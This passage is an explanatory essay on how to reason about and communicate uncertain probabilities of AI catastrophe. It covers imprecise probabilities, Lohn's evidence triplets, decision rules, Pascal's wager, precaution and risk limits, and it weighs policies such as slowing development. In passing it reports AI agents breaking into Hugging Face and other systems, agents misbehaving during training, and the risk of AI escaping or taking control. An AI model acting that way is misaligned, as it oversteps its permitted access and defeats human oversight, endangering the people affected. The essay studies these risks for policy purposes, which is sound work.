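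If the player may choose her colour, she can make her chance of winning the same with either urn by tossing a coin to decide. If a share *r* of the balls in the unknown urn is red, she wins with probability ½r + ½(1 − r), which is 50% whatever *r* is. Avoiding the unknown urn may then be a mistake. She still knows less about what it contains, though, and nobody could tell that from the figure of 50% alone.

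Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for a quality of a person's information that depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and how consistent it is. He expected ambiguity to be high where information is scarce or people's expectations differ widely, such as with the results of research or the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. A hostile superintelligence would be both a result of research and an unfamiliar opponent.

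### Giving a range of probabilities

Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. A person can report that whole range, called a probability interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes growing interest in such models, which researchers already use in statistics, psychology and behavioural economics.

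Wilson and colleagues describe an evaluator who could say that an AI model has a 40% chance of producing inaccurate information, but instead says "between 25% and 50%" to show how little she knows. She thinks an error is at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as heads in one toss. On the betting view of probability, 40% means that she would either buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the model makes an error. With the interval, she would buy the ticket at 25 cents or less, sell it at 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between.

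Ord's estimate for AI, with its margin of a factor of three either way, works as a rough interval. But relevant evidence can make an interval wider. By Bayes' rule, a test result that is four times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't turns an interval of 1% to 50% into one of about 4% to 80%. Someone who starts with the full range of 0 to 100% can never narrow it, because Bayes' rule doesn't move a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. To learn anything, she has to rule out some probabilities at the start, and choosing which ones is a judgement.

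### A die with three unseen faces

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed evidence theory in the 1960s and 1970s. It uses the evidence for and against a claim to construct a range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI catastrophe.

He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank, and to consider how confident they should be that the next roll will show a star. One face in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a confidence of 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star. Two faces certainly have no star, so the Plausibility of a star is the remaining 4/6. A person who has to give a probability might assume that the hidden faces are like the visible ones and say 1/3.

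Belief and Plausibility differ because of the three faces that nobody has seen. Lohn writes the whole state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I], in which C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and

Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I.

The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

A low Belief in something doesn't imply a high Belief in its opposite. Lohn gives the example of a witness who is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The jury can have a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt, but it has no evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still name the right man. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2], with the 0.2 representing ignorance, whereas a juror who gave guilt an ordinary probability of 80% would also be giving innocence a probability of 20%.

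Lohn thinks ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about AI, even where researchers have measured a frequency. In one set of simulated nuclear crises, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Researchers can't tell from that frequency how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would follow a machine's advice.

### What an expert means by 25%

An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might know everything relevant and find that it favours safety by three to one. Her triplet would be [0.25, 0.75, 0]. Or she might know almost nothing, with a scrap of evidence for catastrophe and three scraps against, in which case it could be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn gets 25% from both triplets with the formula

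p = C / (C + N).

The table compares this with another way of turning a triplet into a probability, p = C + I/2, which counts half of the ignorance towards catastrophe.

| Case | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| 25%, nothing unknown | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 25%, nearly everything unknown | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 50% |
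| Some evidence for, none against | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Sceptics, one possible reading | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned, one possible reading | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

The last two rows refer to the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned experts, whose estimates of 0.1% and 25% differed by a factor of 250. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, agreeing about the case for it but disagreeing about how strong the case for safety was and how much was unknown.

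Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the groups' own reasons make it unlikely. The concerned experts were impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, which supports a high C. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which is a reason for a high N. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, so the two groups probably handled ignorance differently as well. Nobody asked them about this directly, so Lohn can't say how large that difference was.

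Lohn's formula is also only one way to turn these numbers into a probability. It leaves out ignorance, which assumes that the missing evidence would point the same way as the evidence found. This is reasonable for a die if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but it is hard to defend when 99.6% of the evidence is missing. If half of the ignorance is counted towards catastrophe instead, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] becomes about 50%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance is in effect a starting probability of 50%, which fits this calculation better than his own formula. The formula's oddest result is for [0.25, 0, 0.75], where someone who had found one modest reason to expect catastrophe, and no reason against, would have to call it certain.

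Splitting the ignorance evenly is no more neutral, because the resulting probability depends on how a person lists the possibilities. If she knows almost nothing and lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets about half. If she lists catastrophe, great prosperity and everything in between, catastrophe gets about a third. She can avoid this by reporting only the triplet, but then she hasn't given a probability.

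### Combining two experts

Lohn next imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Suppose first that neither admits any ignorance, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the entries shows how far the two agree:

- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- one for and one against: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

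The 0.29 is assigned to catastrophe both happening and not happening, which is impossible, and analysts disagree about what to do with it. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining values by their sum, 0.71. The Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and the Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule treats the conflict as a sign that the experts know less than they claim, and adds the 0.29 to ignorance. That gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

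Both rules give a Belief well below the experts' estimates of 15% and 20%, because they treat the experts as independent witnesses. The first expert's evidence favours safety by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, and the second's by 4 to 1. If the two looked at separate evidence, the odds multiply to about 23 to 1 in favour of safety, which is a 4.2% chance of catastrophe. Similarly, two negative medical tests reassure a patient more than one.

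This reasoning treats 50% as the neutral point, so any lower figure counts as evidence of safety. Suppose instead that both experts started at 1%, and that separate discoveries raised their estimates to 15% and 20%. Each discovery would be strong evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining them by Bayes' rule gives about 81%. The same two opinions can therefore support 4% or 81%, depending on where the experts started, which the triplets don't record.

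The result also depends on what the experts meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant only that they didn't know, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Both rules then give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1, because the experts have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it.

Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks that each expert is only 30% reliable. She multiplies the original certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's rule now produces a Belief of 0.078, nearly twice the 0.042 it gave when she trusted the experts completely. This makes sense within the theory, because she has discounted a lot of evidence for safety, but it would surprise a minister that trusting the experts less strengthened the case for catastrophe.

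### Problems with the method

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can lead to paradoxes. In the best-known example, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule discards every combination of diagnoses in which the doctors disagree, which leaves only the tumour. The combined Belief in a tumour is therefore 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

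A defender can reply that this result follows from what the doctors said, because each completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, the Belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, but this conclusion depends heavily on a reliability score that the analyst made up. Assessments of AI catastrophe contain the same kind of conflict between confident experts.

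Those experts are also not independent, since they read many of the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging that multiplies matching entries, takes the square root (for two experts) and rescales the results to add up to one. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their triplets. Real experts share only some of their evidence, so neither pooling nor multiplication quite fits them.

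A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how much there is to find out about superintelligence. Lohn suggests asking an expert what fraction of the information needed for an assessment she has. With a die, that fraction is clear, because anyone who has seen three of the six faces knows that exactly half are missing. An expert on superintelligence who answers "a tenth" is guessing the total amount of information as well as her share of it.

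The entries in a triplet are therefore judgements, just as a p(doom) is. Lohn acknowledges this and thinks policymakers should be equally sceptical of both. In his view, triplets might be less accurate because forecasters have much more practice with probabilities, or more accurate because it can be easier to judge a witness than her claim. Checking their accuracy would be difficult, because a forecaster who says 10% a hundred times gets a Brier score, but one who answers [0, 0, 1] every time makes no claim that could be wrong. Lohn's main aim, though, is clearer communication, which a method can improve without making forecasts more accurate.

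Plausibility figures can mislead readers, because under complete ignorance every claim has a Plausibility of 100%, including the claim that AI will make everyone immortal by 2036. Lohn expects large Plausibility numbers to encourage stronger action on AI, but a newspaper could easily print "catastrophe 99.7% plausible" above an article about an expert who has almost no evidence for it.

### A probability and what would change it

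Many Bayesians think that ordinary probability can express ignorance if people also say how easily their estimates would move. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends giving a precise estimate together with its resilience. A person might say 37% and add that another hour's thought would probably double or halve the figure. Replacing the 37% with "fairly unlikely" would only lose information.

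This works well for Ellsberg's urns. Suppose a player thinks every possible mix in the unknown urn is equally likely. She gives red 50% in both urns. If she then draws a red ball from each and puts it back, her probability of red stays at 50% for the known urn but rises to about 67% for the unknown one. Her greater ignorance about the unknown urn shows in how much a single draw changes her probability.

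Stating resilience also has an advantage over giving a triplet, because others can later check a person's claim about what would change her mind. Anna and Ben made such claims when they said how far a blackout would move their estimates. A triplet shows that evidence is missing but not what that evidence is.

But an estimate can be stable either because it rests on so much evidence that a little more makes no difference, or because nobody expects useful evidence soon. The sceptics and the concerned experts expected even good evidence from before 2030 to bring them only slightly closer together. Their estimates were resilient in that sense, yet neither group had much direct evidence about superintelligence. Anyone who calls an estimate resilient therefore has to say what evidence they mean, such as another hour's thought, five years of news or a full understanding of how advanced AI systems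 form their goals. A resilience statement with that detail does most of what a triplet does, but it doesn't help someone who feels unable to give any probability.

Wilson and colleagues describe a simpler option that many specialists in risk communication favour. The assessor gives a probability and rates the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. Even a careful assessment should get a weak rating if there is little data on the subject, so the rating isn't a criticism of the assessor. By that standard, the knowledge behind every estimate of extinction through AI should be rated weak, whether the estimate is 0.1% or 25%.

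### Two more questions for Hubinger

Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. For example, a senator could ask Hubinger both questions about his warning that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade.

In answer to the first, he could mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which is how he expects superintelligence to arise. These are fairly good evidence for the early steps towards a catastrophe. For the later steps he could offer only arguments, such as the fate of species that met a more intelligent competitor, because there is no superintelligent system to observe.

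He could answer the second question by saying that he considers present chatbots a low risk, that OpenAI paused training after its agents misbehaved, and that AI still depends on people to build and repair things. These points also concern today's systems, and the senator would learn little from them about a superintelligent one.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that Hubinger had summed this up as [0.02, 0.18, 0.8]. Lohn's formula turns that into 10%, so the headline figure would stay the same. But the senator would also know that Hubinger had a Belief of only 2% in extinction and a Disbelief of only 18%, and that he thought four fifths of the relevant evidence was missing. If he had answered [0.1, 0.9, 0], the formula would still give 10%, but he would be claiming that no relevant evidence was missing.

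She would still be relying on Hubinger's judgement for each entry, so his reasons would be more useful to her than the numbers. She could ask a sceptic such as LeCun which of those reasons he rejected. She could also ask Hubinger what evidence was missing and which parts of it might appear within a few years, such as evidence on whether AI systems can take over most AI research.

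## Choosing a policy when the probability is unknown

The senator still has to vote, however carefully she questions Hubinger. Suppose she can either let AI companies continue at full speed or make them slow down, and that AI developed at full speed will be either safe or dangerous. The values in the table are invented, and higher numbers mean better results.

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
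|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −1,000 |
| Slow down | +6 | −200 |

Slowing down lowers the score by 4 points if AI is safe, because new medicines and other benefits arrive later. It raises the score by 800 points if AI is dangerous, because people have longer to find the danger and guard against it. They may still fail, and the score of −200 could represent a one-in-five chance of the same disaster.

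The expected value of a policy is the sum of each result's value multiplied by its probability. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the two policies have expected values of

continue: 10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

slow down: 6(1 − p) − 200p = 6 − 206p.

These are equal when 804p = 4, which makes *p* about 0.5%. Above this break-even probability, slowing down has the higher expected value. For any choice of this kind,

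break-even probability = cost if safe / (cost if safe + gain if dangerous),

which here is 4/(4 + 800).

The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned experts fall on both sides of the threshold above which slowing down is the better choice. At the sceptics' 0.1%, continuing is worth 9.0 and slowing down 5.8. At the concerned group's 25%, continuing is worth −242.5 and slowing down −45.5. But many disagreements about p(doom) would not change the vote. A reader of Hanania's article remarked that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, and both are well above the threshold in this example.

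The senator also has to know what policies forecasters assumed in making their estimates. Another of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology, as some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. If the senator voted against such rules because of these forecasters' optimism, she would remove one of the reasons for it.

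### Rules that need no probability

According to Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, nearly everyone accepts that a decision maker facing uncertainty should discard any dominated policy. A policy is dominated if another is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. This doesn't help the senator yet, because each of her policies is better in one column. Dominitz and Manski think no single rule is best for choosing among the remaining policies, and they count expected value, with subjective probabilities, as one reasonable rule among several.

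The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule of choosing the policy whose worst result is least bad, which economists call maximin. The worst result of continuing is −1,000 and the worst result of slowing down is −200, so under this rule the senator should slow down.

Savage found Wald's rule too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested comparing regrets. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the actual situation. Continuing has a regret of 0 if AI is safe and 800 if it is dangerous. Slowing down has a regret of 4 if AI is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. Under Savage's rule, the senator should choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which again means slowing down.

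If the senator could also choose a permanent ban, worth −150 whether AI is safe or dangerous, Wald's rule would pick it, because slowing down could lead to −200. It would pick the ban even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, which is the kind of result that bothered Savage. Savage's rule still recommends slowing down, which has a largest regret of 50, compared with 160 for the ban. But his rule ignores probabilities too. In the original table, it recommends slowing down even if the chance of danger is one in a billion, so the senator would almost certainly give up 4 points for nothing.

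Someone who uses either rule therefore avoids arguing about *p* but gives great weight to any possibility in the table. Dominitz and Manski think that much of deciding intelligently is drawing up a realistic list of possibilities. A decision maker who lists too few is claiming knowledge she doesn't have, and if she lists too many, she is ignoring some of what she knows.

### If slowing down hands the lead to a rival

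If the leading companies slow down, a careless rival might overtake them and build dangerous AI with fewer safeguards. Many opponents of slowing down consider this possibility realistic, but it is missing from the senator's table. Suppose that it makes slowing down worth −1,200 instead of −200 if AI is dangerous. Continuing is then better in both columns, with 10 against 6 if AI is safe and −1,000 against −1,200 if it is dangerous. The senator should then let the companies continue whether *p* is 0.1% or 90%, so she doesn't need to know whether Hubinger is right.

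In practice she would not know whether a rival would overtake, so she needs a column for each case.

| Policy | AI is safe | Dangerous, no rival overtakes | Dangerous, a rival overtakes if the leaders slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +10 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Slow down | +6 | −200 | −1,200 |

The two rules now lead to different choices. The worst result is −1,000 for continuing and −1,200 for slowing down, so Wald's rule selects continuing. The largest regret is 800 for continuing and 200 for slowing down, so Savage's rule still selects slowing down. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse these rules, which lead to the same choice only in special cases.

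Calculating expected value now requires a second probability, the chance that a rival overtakes. If *p* is 10%, slowing down is better as long as that chance is below about 76%. If *p* is 1%, the limit is about 40%. Two people who agree about the danger of AI can therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about how likely China or a competing company is to overtake.

They may also disagree about what the extra time would achieve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests this with a scenario built on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developer stopped, so the scenario allows a 12-month delay. At full speed, developers would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost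 everything. The chance of irreversibly losing control along the way would be 75%.

The scenario also caps the danger at about 1% a month. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the work would take about 17 of the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the work would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

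In one of Gan's policies, a company does only safety research at first, then develops its models at the usual pace, with more and more computing power to spare for further safety work. Even if productivity is only just high enough for both promises to be kept, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. A pause in which the company used all its computing power to serve customers would reduce the risk much less, because it would produce no new protection and the existing models would still be in use.

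Gan's inputs are judgements, and nobody has measured how far a month of safety research reduces the danger. The calculation still helps the senator see what to ask about a proposed pause: how long a rival would take to catch up, and what researchers would do in the meantime.

### Bengio's 1% and Gowers's 0.1%

Bengio has argued that the exact probability hardly matters. He told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser disaster such as the destruction of democracies, is "not acceptable", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. He was not estimating the chance at 1%, and he gave no time frame for the catastrophe.

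In the original table, 1% is twice the break-even probability, so Bengio's conclusion follows. But a fixed 1% limit can rule out every available policy. Suppose *p* is 10% and slowing down cuts the risk to a fifth of that, or 2%. Both continuing and slowing down would exceed the limit, and the senator would still have to choose the less bad of the two. Bengio's remark works better as a reason to make great efforts to reduce the risk than as a cut-off.

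The mathematician Timothy Gowers starts from the reduction. If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). With about 8.3 billion people alive, the sum is

0.001 × 8.3 billion = 8.3 million.

This assumes 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. If mathematicians removed only a thousandth of a 10% risk, they would save an expected 830,000 lives or so.

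Gowers says he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but his calculation doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both accept the calculation. It does depend on how much mathematicians can reduce the risk, and nobody knows whether that is a tenth of a percentage point or a millionth of that. This uncertainty hardly matters for a few research posts, because they cost so little, but a policy that slows a whole industry needs better evidence that it would work.

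### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely, because believers could gain an eternity of happiness. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might otherwise have lived, which is so many people that even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs all other concerns.

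In the senator's table, for example, the break-even probability would fall from 0.5% to 0.0005% if both losses in the "dangerous" column were a thousand times larger. If the losses were unlimited, any probability above zero would be enough. Economists get similar results with more elaborate models. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who wants the best for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove an extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if she cares a lot about the distant future and expects AI to bring rapid growth.

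The usual reply is that the estimates for AI are not tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100, or even one in 10,000, but get confused at around one in a billion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that putting a risk at one in 1,000 is no reason to dismiss it out of hand. These are good reasons to take Hubinger's 10% seriously, and even the sceptics' 0.1%. But the value of a policy depends on how much it changes the probability. Someone who hopes to lower the risk by one part in a trillion, and needs septillions of future people to make that worthwhile, is reasoning like Pascal even if the total risk is 10%.

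Pascal's argument has another weakness that applies here. There might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, in which case believers could also face an infinite loss. Likewise, slowing AI development might cause extinction by letting a careless rival take the lead. If both options risk unlimited losses, expected value can't be used to choose between them. One remedy is to count only people alive today, as Gowers does, which keeps the numbers large but finite.

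Narayanan and Kapoor are not fully satisfied by this remedy. They point out that a 1% risk to billions of lives would still seem to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They think it would be very unwise to take such measures based on a number that nobody can back up.

### Who owes the public a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether policies based on such forecasts are legitimate. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A small company that relied on these models would lose a great deal, and it could fairly ask why. If the only answer was that Hubinger puts the probability of extinction above 10%, the company would have no way to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor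 do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

This is a strong argument against a law justified only by a p(doom), but it is weaker against laws that have other justifications. For example, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations, and a legislator could cite these publicly reported incidents as a reason to require stricter security in tests, without mentioning extinction.

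People who want to continue developing AI also have to justify their position. If AI is dangerous, companies are exposing everyone to a risk that most people never accepted, and the belief that the risk is small is also controversial. Governments often put the burden of proof on the producer in such cases. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that drug companies can run trials, whereas an AI company can't prove that a future system will never cause a catastrophe, so a rule that demanded such proof would amount to a ban.

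The reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions would backfire also said that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to do some good if it is high. This seems right. When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, whoever has the burden of proof will usually lose, and who should have it is a choice about values.

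### Precaution and the price of delay

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who want to go ahead with a potentially harmful activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI through international law. The paper classes AI as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and argues that such risks could, in theory, require precautionary regulation. It criticises opponents of regulation for using the lack of scientific agreement as a reason to ignore the threat.

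The main objection to the principle is that inaction also carries risk. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that, taken literally, it forbids every option, including doing nothing. After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down nuclear plants as a precaution and for years burned more coal than it otherwise would have, and air pollution from coal kills people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of either error in deciding whether to sign a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI. Wrongly refusing to sign results in extinction, while countries that wrongly sign lose scientific, medical and economic benefits and may fall behind those that don't abide by the treaty.

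The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the cost of delay is enormous. Building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and he hopes that superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 with safe superintelligence. Going ahead then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below

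1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Bostrom's simplest model allows a risk that high, but he doesn't claim that it would be acceptable, because the model ignores who gets the extra years and how much people would value them. Under his fuller models, a high probability of catastrophe is still often acceptable. In many of them, the best course is to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

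The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Häggström, in *full speed ahead*). He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Even someone who stands to gain from longer lives can thus reject the risk. A surgeon would accept a patient's refusal of a risky operation, but one company's decision to build superintelligence would apply to everyone.

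Bostrom's argument and Gowers's sum can be put in the same units. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented all those deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million more people die, and the delay would need to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to make up for that. No technology could stop all deaths at once, and if AI would have prevented a tenth of them, a cut of 0.07 points would be enough. In Gan's scenario, doing safety research first cuts the risk by 67 points, far more than either case requires. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% can't expect any delay to cut it by 0.7 points, however well the companies use the time.

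The sum also counts the benefits as if they were independent of the danger. Another of Hanania's readers objected that an AI able to cure all diseases would probably also be able to kill everyone. Much of the chance that AI is harmless comes from futures in which it never becomes that capable, and in those futures a delay would cause few deaths. The sum leaves out future generations too, as Bostrom does deliberately. They would lose everything from extinction but little from a cure that came a year late. A reasonable version of the precautionary principle could therefore apply only to irreversible harms, and only where waiting would do limited harm.

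### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have official limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two well-known ones. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In Britain, the yearly risk that a nuclear plant kills a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

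Regulators based both limits on risks people already faced. The American aviation authority started from records of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these accidents to faults in aircraft systems, which gave one per ten million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the risk among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. British regulators compared nuclear power with everyday dangers, and their limit of one in 10,000 was roughly a person's yearly chance of dying on the roads at the time.

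Using the constant-rate formula, a reader can convert estimates for AI into yearly figures and compare them with the British limits.

| Estimate | Yearly risk, if constant | Compared with "unacceptable" (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% in ten years | 1 in 95 | About 105 times as high |
| Ord, 10% in a hundred years | 1 in 950 | About 10 times as high |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times as high |
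| Superforecasters in the same tournament, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | About half |

The superforecasters, whose estimate many people cite as reassuring, still gave a risk about 50 times higher than the level Britain regards as broadly acceptable for a nuclear plant. A nuclear operator with such a figure would have to keep looking for practicable ways to reduce it. The AI Futures Project's suggested cap for a single AI company, 1% a month, adds up to about 11% a year, more than a thousand times the "unacceptable" level. (Ord and the AI Futures Project include disasters that people would survive, so their figures are not purely risks of death.)

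The limits don't transfer directly to AI, mainly because AI companies lack the measured failure rates that nuclear operators use to show they comply. An AI company would have to rely on somebody's judgement, and could easily find a more optimistic expert. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk limits should inform decisions about AI but not settle them. They recommend using the limits to help choose capability thresholds, which people can test, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

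The British limits also protect individuals who live near a plant. If AI killed everyone, no survivors could learn from the accident or rebuild. That is a reason to set a much stricter limit for AI, but AI might also bring larger benefits than a power station, which is a reason to loosen it. Comparisons with aviation need particular care, because the one in a billion figure applies to a single kind of fault during one hour of flight, not to the chance that a flight will crash.

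AI companies increasingly ask how much risk a new model adds to some baseline, which avoids the question of how much total risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the baselines differ between companies and shift over time, so the total can rise without anyone noticing. If ten models in a row each raised the risk by 10%, each increase might look small, but together they would raise it to about 2.6 times its original level.

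### Policies that work across the range of estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. By the break-even formula, such a policy must do very little harm if AI is safe and prevent a lot if it is dangerous. Suppose a duty to report incidents with AI agents causes 0.01 points of harm if AI is safe and prevents 50 if it is dangerous. The break-even probability is 0.02%, so the sceptics at 0.1% and the concerned experts at 25% should both support it. If the reports also helped companies prevent more than 0.01 points of harm from ordinary fraud and breakdowns, the duty would be worth having even if the risk of catastrophe were zero.

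Several other measures plausibly meet this test. Stronger security at AI companies would make it harder for AI agents to escape and for criminals to break in. Better cyber defences for hospitals and power grids would help against human attackers, and better monitoring for new diseases would help against natural epidemics. All of these measures have drawbacks. Small companies find reporting duties harder to afford than large ones, security rules can shut out independent researchers, and money spent on disease monitoring cannot be spent on treating patients.

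Research into whether AI is dangerous is also useful across the range of probabilities. If the senator could learn the truth before voting, she would continue if AI was safe and slow down if it was dangerous. In the original table, that knowledge would be worth 0.8 points at a probability of 0.1%, and 3 points at 25%. These are upper limits, because real research gives partial answers and may give them too late. Forecasts of smaller disasters could also help, since people can check them. Harford describes a new project, involving Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population.

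Governments could also prepare to slow AI development without yet doing so, for example by tracking the largest collections of AI chips and agreeing with rival countries on how to check each other's compliance. These preparations would make a careless rival less likely to overtake, addressing the strongest argument against slowing down. They would also give officials new powers over private companies, which the officials could misuse.

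Many stronger proposals fail the test. One example from the AI Futures Project would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable, compared with the half that Gan assumes they use now. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may consider this limit a small sacrifice, but someone who puts it at 0.1% has little reason to accept it.

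Some people who doubt that AI will cause extinction still support modest measures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* rejects most talk of machines that want to destroy humanity, but accepts that people could use AI to do terrible damage. It argues that the debate should concentrate on catastrophes short of extinction, and that the necessary measures are less sweeping than either side tends to think. Other critics object even to modest rules. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the most advanced models, said it would discourage innovation and make AI too risky a business in the state. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

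Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, incident reports and better security would at most delay that outcome. In their view, these measures might even do harm if they led legislators to believe the problem was under control.
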